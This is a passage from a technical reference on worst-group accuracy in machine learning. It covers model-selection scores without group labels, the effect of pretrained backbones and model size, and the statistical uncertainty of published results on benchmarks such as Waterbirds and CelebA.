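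A small artificial problem in the same paper shows how this happens. A linear classifier receives one misleading feature, one reliable feature and 1,200 noise features. With group-balanced sampling, it learns to use the reliable feature and reaches a good WGA. If training continues, it also uses the noise to memorise individual examples, and WGA on new data falls.

A good stopping time for one configuration may be bad for another. Among the five best Waterbirds configurations for group-balanced sampling, the best stopping time averaged 89 epochs with a standard deviation of 101. Researchers therefore have to find a stopping time for each configuration, and the one they find depends on the score they use to compare checkpoints.

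### Selecting by average accuracy

Average validation accuracy is the usual selection score in machine learning and requires no group labels, but it hardly changes when a model fails on a rare group. Misclassifying every blond man in CelebA's validation set lowers it by only 0.9 points (calculated for this reference).

To measure how much this lowers test WGA, Idrissi and colleagues selected from the same trained models twice, once by validation WGA and once by average validation accuracy. The table gives test WGA in per cent, averaged over their four datasets. We calculated the third column from the losses they report.

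| Method | Selected by WGA | Selected by average accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 |
| JTT | 74.1 | 54.4 | 19.7 |
| Sampling equally by class | 76.2 | 63.1 | 13.1 |
| Discarding by class | 69.6 | 45.2 | 24.4 |
| Sampling equally by group | 78.4 | 61.2 | 17.2 |
| Discarding by group | 78.8 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
| GroupDRO | 80.5 | 65.6 | 14.9 |

The selection score matters more here than the method. With selection by average accuracy, the best method, discarding by group, scores 68.4 per cent, which is below the worst method with selection by worst-group accuracy (WGA). GroupDRO also loses first place when selection switches from WGA to average accuracy, and JTT drops from slightly ahead of ERM to 3.5 points behind it.

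Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels are more valuable for model selection than for training. In support of this, using group labels to balance the sampling gained only 2.2 points. But they compared validation worst-group accuracy with only one other selection criterion, average accuracy, which is a particularly poor one. The experiment doesn't show how much a better criterion could recover without group labels.

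### The SubpopBench test of selection scores

Yang and colleagues tested 14 such scores in 2023, none of which uses group labels. They trained models with many methods on each dataset and computed a range of validation metrics throughout training. For each model and metric, they recorded the test WGA of the checkpoint that the metric would select. They then subtracted the WGA of the checkpoint that was best on the test set, which oracle selection would have chosen.

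The table gives the average loss in points for six of them. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the class accuracies. AUROC measures how reliably a model gives higher scores to examples of a class than to other examples.

| Selection score | All 12 datasets | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | CXRMultisite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 2.4 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 3.4 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 6.9 |
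| Smallest gap between class accuracies | 5.5 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| Highest AUROC | 6.7 | 2.6 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| Highest average accuracy | 10.2 | 7.2 | 18.6 | 30.9 | 8.2 |
| Lowest calibration error | 17.9 | 11.0 | 20.5 | 20.3 | 8.2 |

Worst-class accuracy has the smallest average loss and is the best of the 14 scores, or tied for best, on all of the 12 datasets except CelebA and CXRMultisite. On CXRMultisite every score loses between 6.2 and 10.0 points, so none is a good substitute for group labels there. Choosing the smallest accuracy gap between classes works tolerably on most datasets but loses 27.2 points on NICO++, probably because a model can have a small gap by being equally bad at all 60 classes.

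Much of the advantage of worst-class accuracy comes from datasets with unequal classes. On CelebA, CheXpert, CivilComments and MIMICNotes, where one class is much rarer than the other, selecting by average accuracy loses an average of 20.8 points, and selecting by worst-class accuracy loses 2.2. On the six datasets with nearly equal classes, the losses are 3.9 and 2.0 points (calculated for this reference). The paper's main text covers only six datasets, including all four unequal ones, where the average losses across the six are 15.0 and 1.8 points.

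Some of the 2.4 points would be lost even with group labels. In ImageNetBG and Living17 the groups are the classes, so worst-class accuracy and WGA are the same. The losses of 0.7 and 1.6 points on these datasets can come only from differences between the validation and test images. For the other datasets, Yang and colleagues don't report the loss from selecting by validation WGA, which would show how much of each loss is due to the missing group labels.

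The test makes selection look too easy in another respect, because it varies only the stopping time of already trained models. In practice, the same score is also used to choose hyperparameters. The main SubpopBench results include both choices, and seven of the methods in the earlier table of label settings train the same way whether or not the validation data have group labels. Without those labels, their WGA falls by an average of 7.0 points on CelebA and 0.2 on Waterbirds (calculated for this reference). Yang and colleagues report an average drop of less than 2 points across all methods, which obscures losses as large as the one on CelebA.

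### When worst-class accuracy fails

A class's accuracy weights its groups by size. Suppose that a hidden group makes up a share $\pi$ of its class in the validation data. Model B is better than model A on the hidden group by $d_{\text{hidden}}$ points, and A is better than B on the rest of the class by $d_{\text{rest}}$ points. B then has the higher class accuracy only if

$$\pi\,d_{\text{hidden}}>(1-\pi)\,d_{\text{rest}}.$$

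The Waterbirds validation set is evenly split, so $\pi$ is one half and gains in one group count as much as losses in the other. In the CelebA validation set, blond men are about 6 per cent of the blond people, so one point lost on blond women cancels out almost 16 points gained on blond men (calculated for this reference).

The following invented example has two classes, with a hidden group that makes up 5 per cent of class 2. All figures are accuracies in per cent:

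| Model | Class 1 | Class 2 | Hidden group | Rest of class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 40 | 92.6 |
| B | 88 | 88 | 80 | 88.4 |

Selecting by worst-class accuracy favours model A, with 90 per cent against 88 for model B, although A's WGA is half of B's. It would favour B if the hidden group made up more than about 9.5 per cent of its class. With CelebA's 6 per cent, we would still select A. With the even split of Waterbirds, we would select B, because accuracy on class 2 would be 84 per cent for B and 66 for A.

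Worst-class accuracy can also fail to reflect accuracy on a hidden group, whatever the group's size, if another class is harder. If both models in the example scored below 80 per cent on class 1, class 1 alone would determine their worst-class accuracy, and improving the hidden group in class 2 would not affect the selection.

Worst-class accuracy works well when the worst group makes up much of the worst class, or when accuracy rises and falls together across all the groups in that class. The second condition probably explains why the losses are only 0.4 points on CheXpert and 0.1 on MIMICNotes, where the main difficulty is class imbalance. A researcher who can label even a few hundred validation examples can estimate $\pi$ and see whether it is a safe choice to use worst-class accuracy.

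### Scores selected on the test set

Yang and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of how they selected models when all group labels were known. In the appendix with the full results, they describe oracle selection by test WGA, "to identify the best possible performance for each algorithm". The main text describes selection on the validation set and mentions no exception, and the appendix on backbones gives validation WGA as the criterion for its own experiments with known attributes.

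The published scores fit the first description, because ERM scores higher on CelebA and ImageNetBG with all labels than with validation labels only, even though it never trains on these labels. Before quoting the all-labels scores, readers should still check in the SubpopBench code which split is used to select the hyperparameters and which is used to select the checkpoint.

An oracle-selection score estimates what a method could achieve with nearly ideal model selection. A large gap between this score and the method's validation-selected score suggests that improving selection could help more than further changes to training. However, nobody could obtain the oracle score in practice, because it requires the test labels. It therefore shouldn't be reported in the same column as validation-selected scores, or used to claim that a new method beats an older one whose models were selected on validation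 data.

Comparing two methods by their oracle scores is fairer but still favours methods whose results vary more. Suppose that 16 configurations all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent on the 642 test images of waterbirds on land. If their errors are independent, the highest score among them will on average be 2.8 points above the true accuracy (calculated for this reference). Retraining the best-scoring configuration with new seeds, as SubpopBench does, removes only part of this advantage, because the test images stay the same.

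### Averaging over the worst groups

Even with complete group labels, validation WGA is unreliable for choosing a configuration or checkpoint when there are many small groups and accuracy on the worst one is often near zero. This happens in *Stylized Meta-Album*, where combining $K$ classes with $K$ styles gives $K^2$ groups.

The alternative that Mussard and colleagues propose, Top-M worst-group accuracy, is the mean over the $M$ groups with the lowest accuracy. If $a_{(1)}\le a_{(2)}\le\dots\le a_{(G)}$ are the accuracies of the $G$ groups in ascending order, the score is

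$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}a_{(j)}.$$

The Top-$M$ score is the mean accuracy over the $M$ worst groups. It equals worst-group accuracy (WGA) when $M=1$ and adjusted accuracy, the plain mean over all $G$ groups, when $M=G$. Suppose the three worst groups score 0, 5 and 10 per cent under one configuration and 0, 30 and 35 per cent under another. Both configurations have a WGA of zero, but their Top-3 scores are 5 and 21.7 per cent.

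They tested Top-3 selection on restyled photographs of textures, discarding examples before training so that all groups were the same size. For each number of groups, they drew ten sets of classes and styles and ran each with five seeds. They judged the final models by ordinary WGA on the test set. With $K=4$ or more, models selected by the Top-3 score had higher test WGA than models selected by validation WGA. With $K=8$, even selecting by plain validation accuracy did slightly better than selecting by validation WGA.

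This last result is consistent with the heavy losses from selecting by average accuracy on CelebA. Mussard and colleagues balanced their validation sets over the groups, so plain accuracy is close to adjusted accuracy and a rare group counts as much as any other. Selecting by WGA does so badly because the groups are small. Each has at most about 24 validation images, so a single image shifts its accuracy by at least four points (calculated for this reference).

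Their search method may also exaggerate the benefit. They used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to choose the next configuration, and a long run of zeros doesn't help it choose. The random search in SubpopBench doesn't use earlier scores, although it too would have no basis for choosing among tied configurations. The main result also comes from one training method and one dataset, so the best value of $M$ for other data is unknown. For Waterbirds, which has four groups of at least 133 validation images, there is little reason to replace WGA.

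### Validation sets with few rare examples

Standard benchmarks usually have more validation examples from rare groups than a real project would. If the Waterbirds validation set had the same proportions as the training set, it would contain about 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133 (calculated for this reference).

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, removed this advantage. They compared five methods for correcting image models, including GroupDRO and DFR, on small datasets with a very strong spurious correlation, and kept the correlation in the validation data. They chose the number of training epochs by the average accuracy over the groups. They found model selection and hyperparameter tuning unreliable with so few minority-group examples in the validation set, and they regard this as a serious obstacle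 to using such methods in areas like medical diagnosis.

If the validation set contained only two examples from the hidden group, model B of the two invented models above would fail to outscore model A on them about 35 per cent of the time, although it is right twice as often (calculated for this reference). Correct group labels don't make up for having so few examples. A researcher would do better to move some of the rare training examples into the validation set, or to collect more of them, than to look for a better selection criterion.

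One of the methods in the study, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, has a score that needs no group labels. A generator changes an image just enough to make the model predict another class, and a teacher, who could be a human expert, judges whether the image now belongs to that class. The score, called feedback accuracy, is the share of changes the teacher accepts. If the model's prediction switches from landbird to waterbird when only the background changes, the teacher rejects the change and the score drops. This method still requires annotation, because expert judgements replace the group labels.

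### Selecting by inferred groups

Another approach is to estimate the groups with an algorithm and then select by accuracy on the worst one. GEORGE, a method from 2020, clusters a network's features and keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy on the worst cluster.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, infer groups from mistakes, much as JTT does. They train a network for one to three epochs, then split each class into an "easy" branch of examples the network classified correctly and a "hard" branch of those it got wrong. The network then learns to predict the branch as well as the class, and they can repeat the split to form a tree. On test images, the hard branches contained 74 per cent of the waterbirds on land and 73 per cent of the blond men.

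The method groups the validation examples by the branch that the network predicts for them and takes the lowest accuracy of any branch, called pseudo-WGA. It uses this score to choose the hyperparameters, the checkpoint after the first round, and the depth of the tree. Without any group labels, it reached a test WGA of 88.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 86.1 per cent on CelebA.

To check the score, Garg and colleagues measured how closely its ranking of the epochs agreed with the ranking by true WGA. A rank correlation of one would mean perfect agreement:

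| Dataset | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.92 |
| CMNIST | 0.90 |
| Waterbirds | 0.87 |
| ISIC (skin lesions, with coloured patches as the attribute) | 0.71 |
| UMNIST (digits 0–4 or 5–9, with few eights in training) | 0.43 |

The high correlation on CelebA is encouraging, because worst-class accuracy is weak there. A plausible cause of the low correlation on UMNIST is that the briefly trained network already recognised many of the rare eights, so the hard branch no longer matched the rare group. The harm was small, since ordinary training also does well on that dataset. The harm would be larger on data where the rare group is not the one the network gets wrong first, as LaBonte and colleagues found on CivilComments.

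Pseudo-WGA also measures something different from WGA. The predicted branch determines the predicted class, so the accuracy within a branch is the share of examples sent there that belong to that class. WGA is the share of a true group's examples that the model classifies correctly. On CelebA, trees with a true test WGA of 86 per cent had a pseudo-WGA of about 70 per cent on the validation data. Pseudo-WGA can help to rank checkpoints, but it does not estimate accuracy on the worst group.

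The correlations don't show how many points of WGA are lost by selecting with the score instead of an oracle, or how well the score ranks different configurations. Comparing it directly with worst-class accuracy on the same checkpoints would measure both and require no further training. Researchers who save every checkpoint's validation predictions can apply each selection score afterwards and report the test WGA of the selected model. On a benchmark with group labels, this also shows whether a new method keeps its lead when the labels are unavailable for selection.

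## Choosing the pretrained backbone

A pretrained backbone is a network already trained on other data. Changing it can affect worst-group accuracy (WGA) more than changing the method does, so a comparison of methods should either hold the backbone fixed or vary it deliberately.

Yang and colleagues start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for images and from BERT for text. For MIMICNotes, which they reduce to 5,000 word statistics per patient, they use a small three-layer network. The other exception is Living17, where they train from scratch. Its photographs come from ImageNet, so a backbone pretrained on ImageNet would already have learned, from labelled examples, the subclasses that are supposed to be new in the test set.

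Training from scratch makes the test valid but much harder, because the network must learn visual features from 39,780 images. ERM reaches only 27.7 per cent WGA on Living17, because of both the missing pretraining and the shift. ImageNetBG also comes from ImageNet, but Yang and colleagues keep the pretrained backbone there. That backbone has already learned the nine object classes, which may be one reason the methods score so similarly on that dataset.

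### What happens when the backbone changes

Yang and colleagues also ran ERM, JTT and DFR with other pretrained backbones. For images, they compared ResNet-50 with ViT-B, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives WGA in per cent for seven of their eleven combinations, with group labels available. The CLIP rows use networks pretrained to match images with their captions, and the other rows use ordinary supervised pretraining.

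| Backbone | Pretraining images | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DFR | CheXpert, ERM | NICO++, ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, 1.2 million | 76.5 | 90.2 | 59.2 | 25.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21K, 14 million | 74.5 | 90.2 | 51.4 | 40.0 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1K, 1.2 million | 51.2 | 80.4 | 40.4 | 20.0 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K, 14 million | 69.9 | 87.2 | 47.5 | 48.0 |
| ViT-B | SWAG, 3.6 billion | 82.7 | 87.5 | 48.7 | 50.0 |
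| ViT-B, CLIP | OpenAI, 400 million | 40.4 | 78.2 | 42.2 | 33.3 |
| ViT-B, CLIP | LAION-2B, 2.3 billion | 39.6 | 75.5 | 49.2 | 33.3 |

On Waterbirds, ERM with a ViT-B gains 31.5 points when the network is pretrained on SWAG, a collection of Instagram photographs labelled by their hashtags, instead of ImageNet-1K. The best and worst methods on this dataset are only 21.9 points apart in SubpopBench's main results with all group labels. However, the gain looks large partly because the ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-1K does badly, and the SWAG network is only 6.2 points better than the standard ResNet-50. The backbone results have no error bars, and ERM with the standard ResNet-50 scores from 67.0 to 76.5 per cent on Waterbirds within the same paper.

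DFR gains only 7.1 points from the same change, so its lead over ERM shrinks from 29.2 points to 4.8 (calculated for this reference). DFR would therefore look like a large improvement in a paper that used the first backbone, but a modest one in a paper that used the SWAG network.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the best architecture depends on the dataset, with ResNets ahead on CheXpert and vision transformers ahead on NICO++. On NICO++, though, the ViT-B leads only with larger pretraining sets. When both networks are pretrained on ImageNet-1K, the ResNet-50 scores five points higher. They also conclude that larger pretraining sets give better results, but the CLIP results don't fit this pattern. The CLIP network pretrained on 2.3 billion images has the lowest ERM score on Waterbirds.

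The differences are just as large for text. On CivilComments without group labels, ERM scores 65.6 per cent with BERT and 14.7 per cent with GPT-2, an early text-generating model. GPT-2's score is far below random guessing between two classes, so the classifier probably labelled nearly everything in its worst group as the more common class, non-toxic. DFR raises GPT-2's score to 51.7 per cent.

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT and was pretrained on more text, but ERM scores 4.6 points lower with RoBERTa. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, also reports that RoBERTa scored 3.3 points lower than BERT on CivilComments, although it did better on language inference. With the best version of DFR for each network, the two scored almost the same, at 72.1 and 71.8 per cent.

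### Three possible explanations

There are at least three reasons why a ViT-B might do better on Waterbirds after SWAG pretraining:

- **Better features.** A network that has seen more varied images may represent objects and backgrounds more separately, which would help on many tasks.
- **Resemblance to the test data.** Billions of Instagram photographs probably include many birds, some of them waterbirds on land. The network may already have seen plenty of examples like those in the rare group.
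- **Fine-tuning settings.** The learning rates and optimiser may suit one pretrained network and not another. SubpopBench publishes search ranges for ResNet, BERT and the small network for MIMICNotes, but none for ViT-B or GPT-2.

The DFR scores are evidence against the simplest version of the first explanation. Even with ImageNet-1K pretraining, the ViT-B's features were good enough to reach 80.4 per cent once DFR had refitted the final layer. Most of ERM's gain therefore seems to come from relying less on the background, rather than from becoming able to recognise birds. This evidence isn't conclusive. DFR refits the final layer only after ERM has fine-tuned the rest of the network, so poor fine-tuning settings could lower both scores. Waterbirds also contains some wrong labels, which may leave DFR little room to improve near 90 per cent.

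The CheXpert result fits the second explanation. SWAG pretraining uses Instagram images, few of which are chest X-rays, and it raises the ViT-B's score on CheXpert by only 8.3 points. But the gain would also be small if SWAG's features were better only for everyday photographs.

One experiment could separate the three explanations. Researchers would pretrain the same architecture on a small image collection, a large one, and a copy of the large one with every bird photograph replaced by a non-bird image. They would then fine-tune each network with its own wide search over optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and training length. If the wider search closes the gap in worst-group accuracy between the small and large collections, the original settings caused it. If the gap remains after the search but disappears when the birds are removed, it comes from the resemblance between the pretraining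 images and the benchmark. If it remains in both cases, the larger collection produces better features in general. Pretraining on another copy that lacks only the photographs of waterbirds on land would show whether that rare combination itself matters.

The first part needs no new pretraining. Anyone with the public ViT-B weights could rerun the search on Waterbirds and see how far the 51.2 per cent figure rises.

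### Model size and fine-tuning details

A larger backbone from the same family doesn't reliably have a higher WGA either. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, an image network, and five sizes of BERT. In each family, the largest network has about 25 times as many parameters as the smallest. When they balanced the classes in a way that suited the dataset, WGA generally rose with size, by up to 12 points among networks that fitted every training example and up to 40 among those that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, larger networks had no higher WGA, and sometimes lower, most clearly on CivilComments. Average accuracy rose with size in every case, even when WGA did not.

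Class balancing helps to reconcile earlier results on model size. In a 2021 study of pretrained ResNets, larger networks did not lower WGA, but the study did not balance the classes. When LaBonte and colleagues repeated it with balancing, increasing model size helped much more on Waterbirds than it had without balancing. On CelebA, balancing raised the scores of all the ResNets but did not change the trend with size.

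The balancing method matters because the models were trained for a long time. On CelebA and CivilComments, sampling equally from each class or giving the rarer class more weight worked at first, but WGA later fell to about the level of unbalanced training. The likely cause is again that the network memorises the rare examples it sees most often. Discarding examples from the larger class avoids this, but it lowered WGA on Waterbirds, where it leaves fewer landbirds on water. Discarding only part of the larger class, then sampling equally from the classes that remain, did best on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

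These results come from one fixed recipe for each dataset. LaBonte and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.0001 for every model size, and trained for 100 epochs on Waterbirds and 20 on the other datasets. They did not stop early because they wanted to study networks trained to completion, and they note that well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent the collapse. A larger network might need different settings from a smaller one, so the study can't separate the effect of size from the effect of tuning. It does show that the ranking of backbones may change when the classes are balanced differently.

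### Scaling vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning. A user describes each class in words, and the model picks the description closest to the image. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models this way on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars, the dataset with two shortcuts. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, and their 24 training sets contain 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs.

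The table shows how each score relates to size. The first two rows are rank correlations over all the models. The other rows come from 26 comparisons in which only network size changed.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Mean change with a larger network, in points | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |
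| Comparisons in which the score rose | 25 | 10 | 12 |

Larger networks thus recognise objects better, but they are no more reliable on the worst group. The average loss of 4.2 points is not consistent across models, though. In one family trained on LAION-2B, UrbanCars WGA goes from 72.8 to 48.8, then 70.0, then 78.4 per cent as the network grows. ImageNet accuracy is also a poor guide to worst-group performance. Two of the models score 83.1 and 83.0 per cent on ImageNet but 86.4 and 31.2 per cent on UrbanCars.

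Sarridis and colleagues also argue that careful selection of training data improves WGA by up to 25 points. This figure comes from UrbanCars, where models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B average 78.7 per cent and those trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B average 54.1. The two averages cover different architectures, so we can't attribute the whole gap to data selection. In the same results, models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and those trained on its unfiltered counterpart, CommonPool-1B, both average 62.0 per cent on UrbanCars. On CelebA, however, the DataComp-1B models average 81.1 per cent and the CommonPool-1B models 52.7. Filtering seems to help in some cases, but how much depends on the benchmark.

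The wording of the class descriptions also matters. With a different set of prompts, the correlation between parameter count and UrbanCars WGA was 0.19 instead of 0.05. These models were not fine-tuned on CelebA or UrbanCars, so the results reflect correlations learned from the web and can't show how the same networks would behave after ERM on a biased training set. Even so, the best CelebA score, 89.2 per cent, is close to the 90.4 per cent that DFR reaches in SubpopBench with all the group labels.

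### Current language and multimodal models

Some older image benchmarks are too easy for models that take both images and text and answer in words. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) leaves out Waterbirds and CelebA for this reason and instead searches ordinary photographs for objects or scenery that a model relies on. The method picks the cue with the largest effect for each object, so it finds severe cases, not typical ones. GPT-4o-mini recognised objects in 88.0 per cent of images with that cue present and 67.6 per cent without it. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports gaps of 31 to 50 points between images with and without misleading cues, and prompting did not close them. A high score on Waterbirds therefore doesn't mean that a model has stopped using shortcuts.

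For text, small fine-tuned networks were still competitive in mid-2025. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) compared models on toxic language, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa detected toxicity most accurately, at 79 per cent, ahead of the prompted language models.

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, ran Gemma 3 12B on CivilComments and MultiNLI with a plain prompt and no fine-tuning. They averaged the accuracy on the two classes within each group and took the lowest group average, which was 66.5 per cent on CivilComments and 83.8 per cent on MultiNLI. These figures aren't comparable with SubpopBench's, because averaging the two classes hides the worse one, and the MultiNLI groups are genres of text instead of combinations of class and negation.

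Marchenko and Somov's test of whether prompts transfer between models is more useful here. Four optimised prompts had significantly improved Gemma's accuracy on the group that was worst at the start. They then ran the same prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, which are about as accurate as Gemma with the plain prompt. None of the gains carried over, and in three of the eight combinations of prompt and model, the prompt significantly reduced accuracy on that group. A prompt's gain, like a training method's, can therefore depend on the model used to develop it. None of these three models was among the strongest by late 2026, so the results don't show how the strongest models would do.

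### Tree ensembles for tabular data

With tabular data, the best baseline may not be a neural network. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 kinds of model on eight datasets about subjects such as income, diabetes and credit risk, training more than 340,000 configurations. Four of the 17 were tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, and these were trained for ordinary accuracy without any attempt to protect a group.

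The tree ensembles matched or beat the methods designed for robustness or fairness on every dataset. Another method had a higher best worst-group accuracy on only two datasets, and neither difference was statistically significant. The tree ensembles also needed much less compute. On the largest dataset, 12,000 configurations of XGBoost, a popular tree ensemble, took one day on a CPU, while 3,250 runs of a robust neural method took 58 days of GPU time.

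Gardner and colleagues don't claim to know why trees do so well. The study ran GroupDRO and similar methods only on neural networks, because these methods need a differentiable model. The trees' success could come from the kind of model, from combining many trees, or from higher accuracy overall. The groups combined two personal attributes, such as race and sex, and did not separate the classes as the groups in Waterbirds do, so a model could do badly on one class within a group and still have a respectable WGA.

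A tree ensemble would be a natural baseline for MIMICNotes, a SubpopBench dataset that is in effect a table of word statistics, but the benchmark's 20 methods do not include one. Researchers have since begun to adapt pretrained networks to tables, so a new comparison should include one of these networks too.

### When to fix the backbone and when to vary it

To test whether a new method beats an older one, researchers should use the same architecture and pretrained weights for both. ResNet-50 and BERT remain useful for this because so many published scores use them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* still used both in late 2025. Researchers should report the pretraining data as well as the architecture, since the data can change the result.

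To claim that the method works in general, the researcher needs to test it on at least one more backbone, preferably one with much stronger pretraining. The researcher should run both ERM and the new method on each backbone, with a separate hyperparameter search for each combination, and report the new method's lead over ERM on each backbone. If the scores are averaged over backbones, readers can't see whether the lead shrinks, as DFR's does. If only the new method is run on the stronger backbone, the researcher may credit it with gains that ERM might have made as well.

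Someone building a model for their own data can treat the backbone as a hyperparameter and choose it by validation WGA. This may even save labelling. On Waterbirds, ERM with the SWAG network scores 82.7 per cent without any group labels, while GroupDRO on the standard ResNet-50 scores 78.6 with all the group labels. But when testing generalisation to unseen groups, as in Living17, the researcher must first find out what the pretraining data contained. If that is unknown, training from scratch is safer.

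## Estimating the uncertainty of a worst-group score

A worst-group accuracy (WGA) is an estimate, as the spread of ERM's Waterbirds scores within the SubpopBench paper suggests. It has four sources of error:

- **The seed.** Training again with a different data order gives a different model.
- **The test group.** The worst group may contain only a few dozen examples.
- **The search.** Another set of random draws might have found better or worse hyperparameters.
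- **The minimum.** When several groups have similar true accuracies, the lowest score tends to come from a group that had bad luck.

The ± beside a published score usually covers only the seed. (Unless a source is named, the tests, standard errors and probabilities below were calculated for this reference.)

### What three runs can establish

In SubpopBench's results with all group labels, ERM scores 69.1 ± 4.7 per cent on Waterbirds and GroupDRO 78.6 ± 1.0, each from three runs. Welch's t-test compares two means without assuming that both methods vary equally. It divides the difference by its standard error:

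$$t=\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n+s_2^2/n}},$$

where $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ are the means, $s_1$ and $s_2$ the standard deviations over runs, and $n$ the number of runs per method. If the ± values are standard deviations, $t$ is 3.4. With so few runs the test has only 2.2 degrees of freedom, so $t$ would have to reach about 4 for significance at the 5 per cent level. GroupDRO's lead of 9.5 points falls short.

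However, the ± values may be standard errors rather than standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how much single runs vary, while a standard error describes the uncertainty of their mean and is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt n$ for $n$ runs. According to course notes from the University of Edinburgh, papers are sometimes unclear about which they report. Yang and colleagues call theirs a standard deviation, but their NICO++ scores fit a standard error better.

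Some NICO++ test groups seem to be so small that accuracy moves in large steps, so we can guess the scores of individual runs. JTT's score of 30.6 ± 2.3 fits runs of 25, 33.3 and 33.3 per cent. Their standard deviation is 3.9 if we divide the squared deviations by three, and dividing that by $\sqrt3$ gives 2.3. ERM's 35.0 ± 4.1 likewise fits runs of 25, 40 and 40. Eight of the ten different NICO++ entries with a non-zero ± can be reproduced this way using only the scores 25, 30, 33.3 and 40.

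Dividing by three is the default in NumPy's standard deviation function, as the SciPy documentation points out, while the usual estimate from a sample divides by two. With three runs the choice changes the result by 22 per cent. The script that compiles the SubpopBench tables would settle the question. Until someone checks it, the comparison of ERM and GroupDRO has two possible results:

| | ± is a standard deviation | ± is a standard error |
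|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of ERM's runs | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| Standard deviation of GroupDRO's runs | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Welch's $t$ | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| p-value | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 95% interval for GroupDRO's lead, in points | −2 to 21 | −14 to 33 |

If the ± is a standard error, even DFR's lead of 21.9 points over ERM on Waterbirds has a p-value of 0.06. Other studies have found a clear benefit from DFR on this dataset, so the lead is probably real, but three runs are too few to demonstrate it when ERM's score varies this much.

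### Significance tests with five runs

Idrissi and colleagues ran each configuration five times and state that their ± values are standard deviations. The runs differ in data order, in which examples are discarded, and in the initial weights of the final layer. They compared methods using the Alexander–Govern test, which checks whether several means are equal when the methods' scores vary by different amounts. They ran the test separately for methods that train with group labels and methods that train without them, on each of their four datasets.

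Most methods with equal access to labels were indistinguishable. The paper names two exceptions. GroupDRO did better than the other group-label methods on MultiNLI, and discarding by class did worse than the other methods without group labels on CivilComments.

The second exception is incomplete. A test of several means can show that they are not all equal, but not which ones differ. On CivilComments, ERM scored 61.3 ± 2.0 and JTT scored 67.8 ± 1.6. Welch's $t$ for this difference is 5.7, with a p-value below 0.001, so ERM was also clearly behind JTT.

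Two methods can differ even when the measured difference is not statistically significant. On CelebA, class-balanced sampling scored 7.3 points higher than JTT, but JTT's scores had a standard deviation of 7.7 points across five runs, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a large one.

*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reviews several fairness studies that found similar instability. In one, changing only the seed caused large changes in the fairness of language models. In another, on clinical text, methods for reducing bias showed no significant improvement once the researchers accounted for randomness in training.

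Whether differences between seeds carry over to new data depends on the task. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Jordan in which seeds' performance on one test set had a correlation of only 3.1 per cent with their performance on a second. In the 2026 paper's own experiments, on guarantees against small changes to the input, the correlations were 45.5 and 96.3 per cent.

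The three ERM models trained on Waterbirds probably differ in true worst-group accuracy. If they had the same true accuracy, their scores on the 642 test images in the worst group would have a standard deviation of only about 1.8 points. The actual standard deviation is at least 4.7 points. A user who trains once by ERM could therefore get a much better or worse model than the mean suggests.

### How many examples the worst group contains

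Suppose that a model's true accuracy on a group is $a$ and that the test set contains $n_g$ independent examples from it. The standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n_g}}.$$

The next table applies this to a model with a true accuracy of 80 per cent. The test count for Waterbirds is exact, and the count for NICO++ is the planned size. The other counts are approximate. Those for the hospital datasets assume that each group makes up the same share of the test set as of the training set.

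| Dataset | Test examples in a small group | Standard error, in points | Change from one example, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 642 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| MIMICNotes | 270 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| CelebA | 180 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| CheXpert | 101 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| CXRMultisite | 68 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| NICO++ | 50 | 5.7 | 2.0 |

DFR's score on CelebA with all group labels is 90.4 ± 0.1 per cent, but the ± 0.1 understates the uncertainty. A model that classifies 90.4 per cent of about 180 blond men correctly has a standard error of 2.2 points on that group, and a 95 per cent interval from about 85 to 94. Running more seeds would not remove this error, because every run is tested on the same men.

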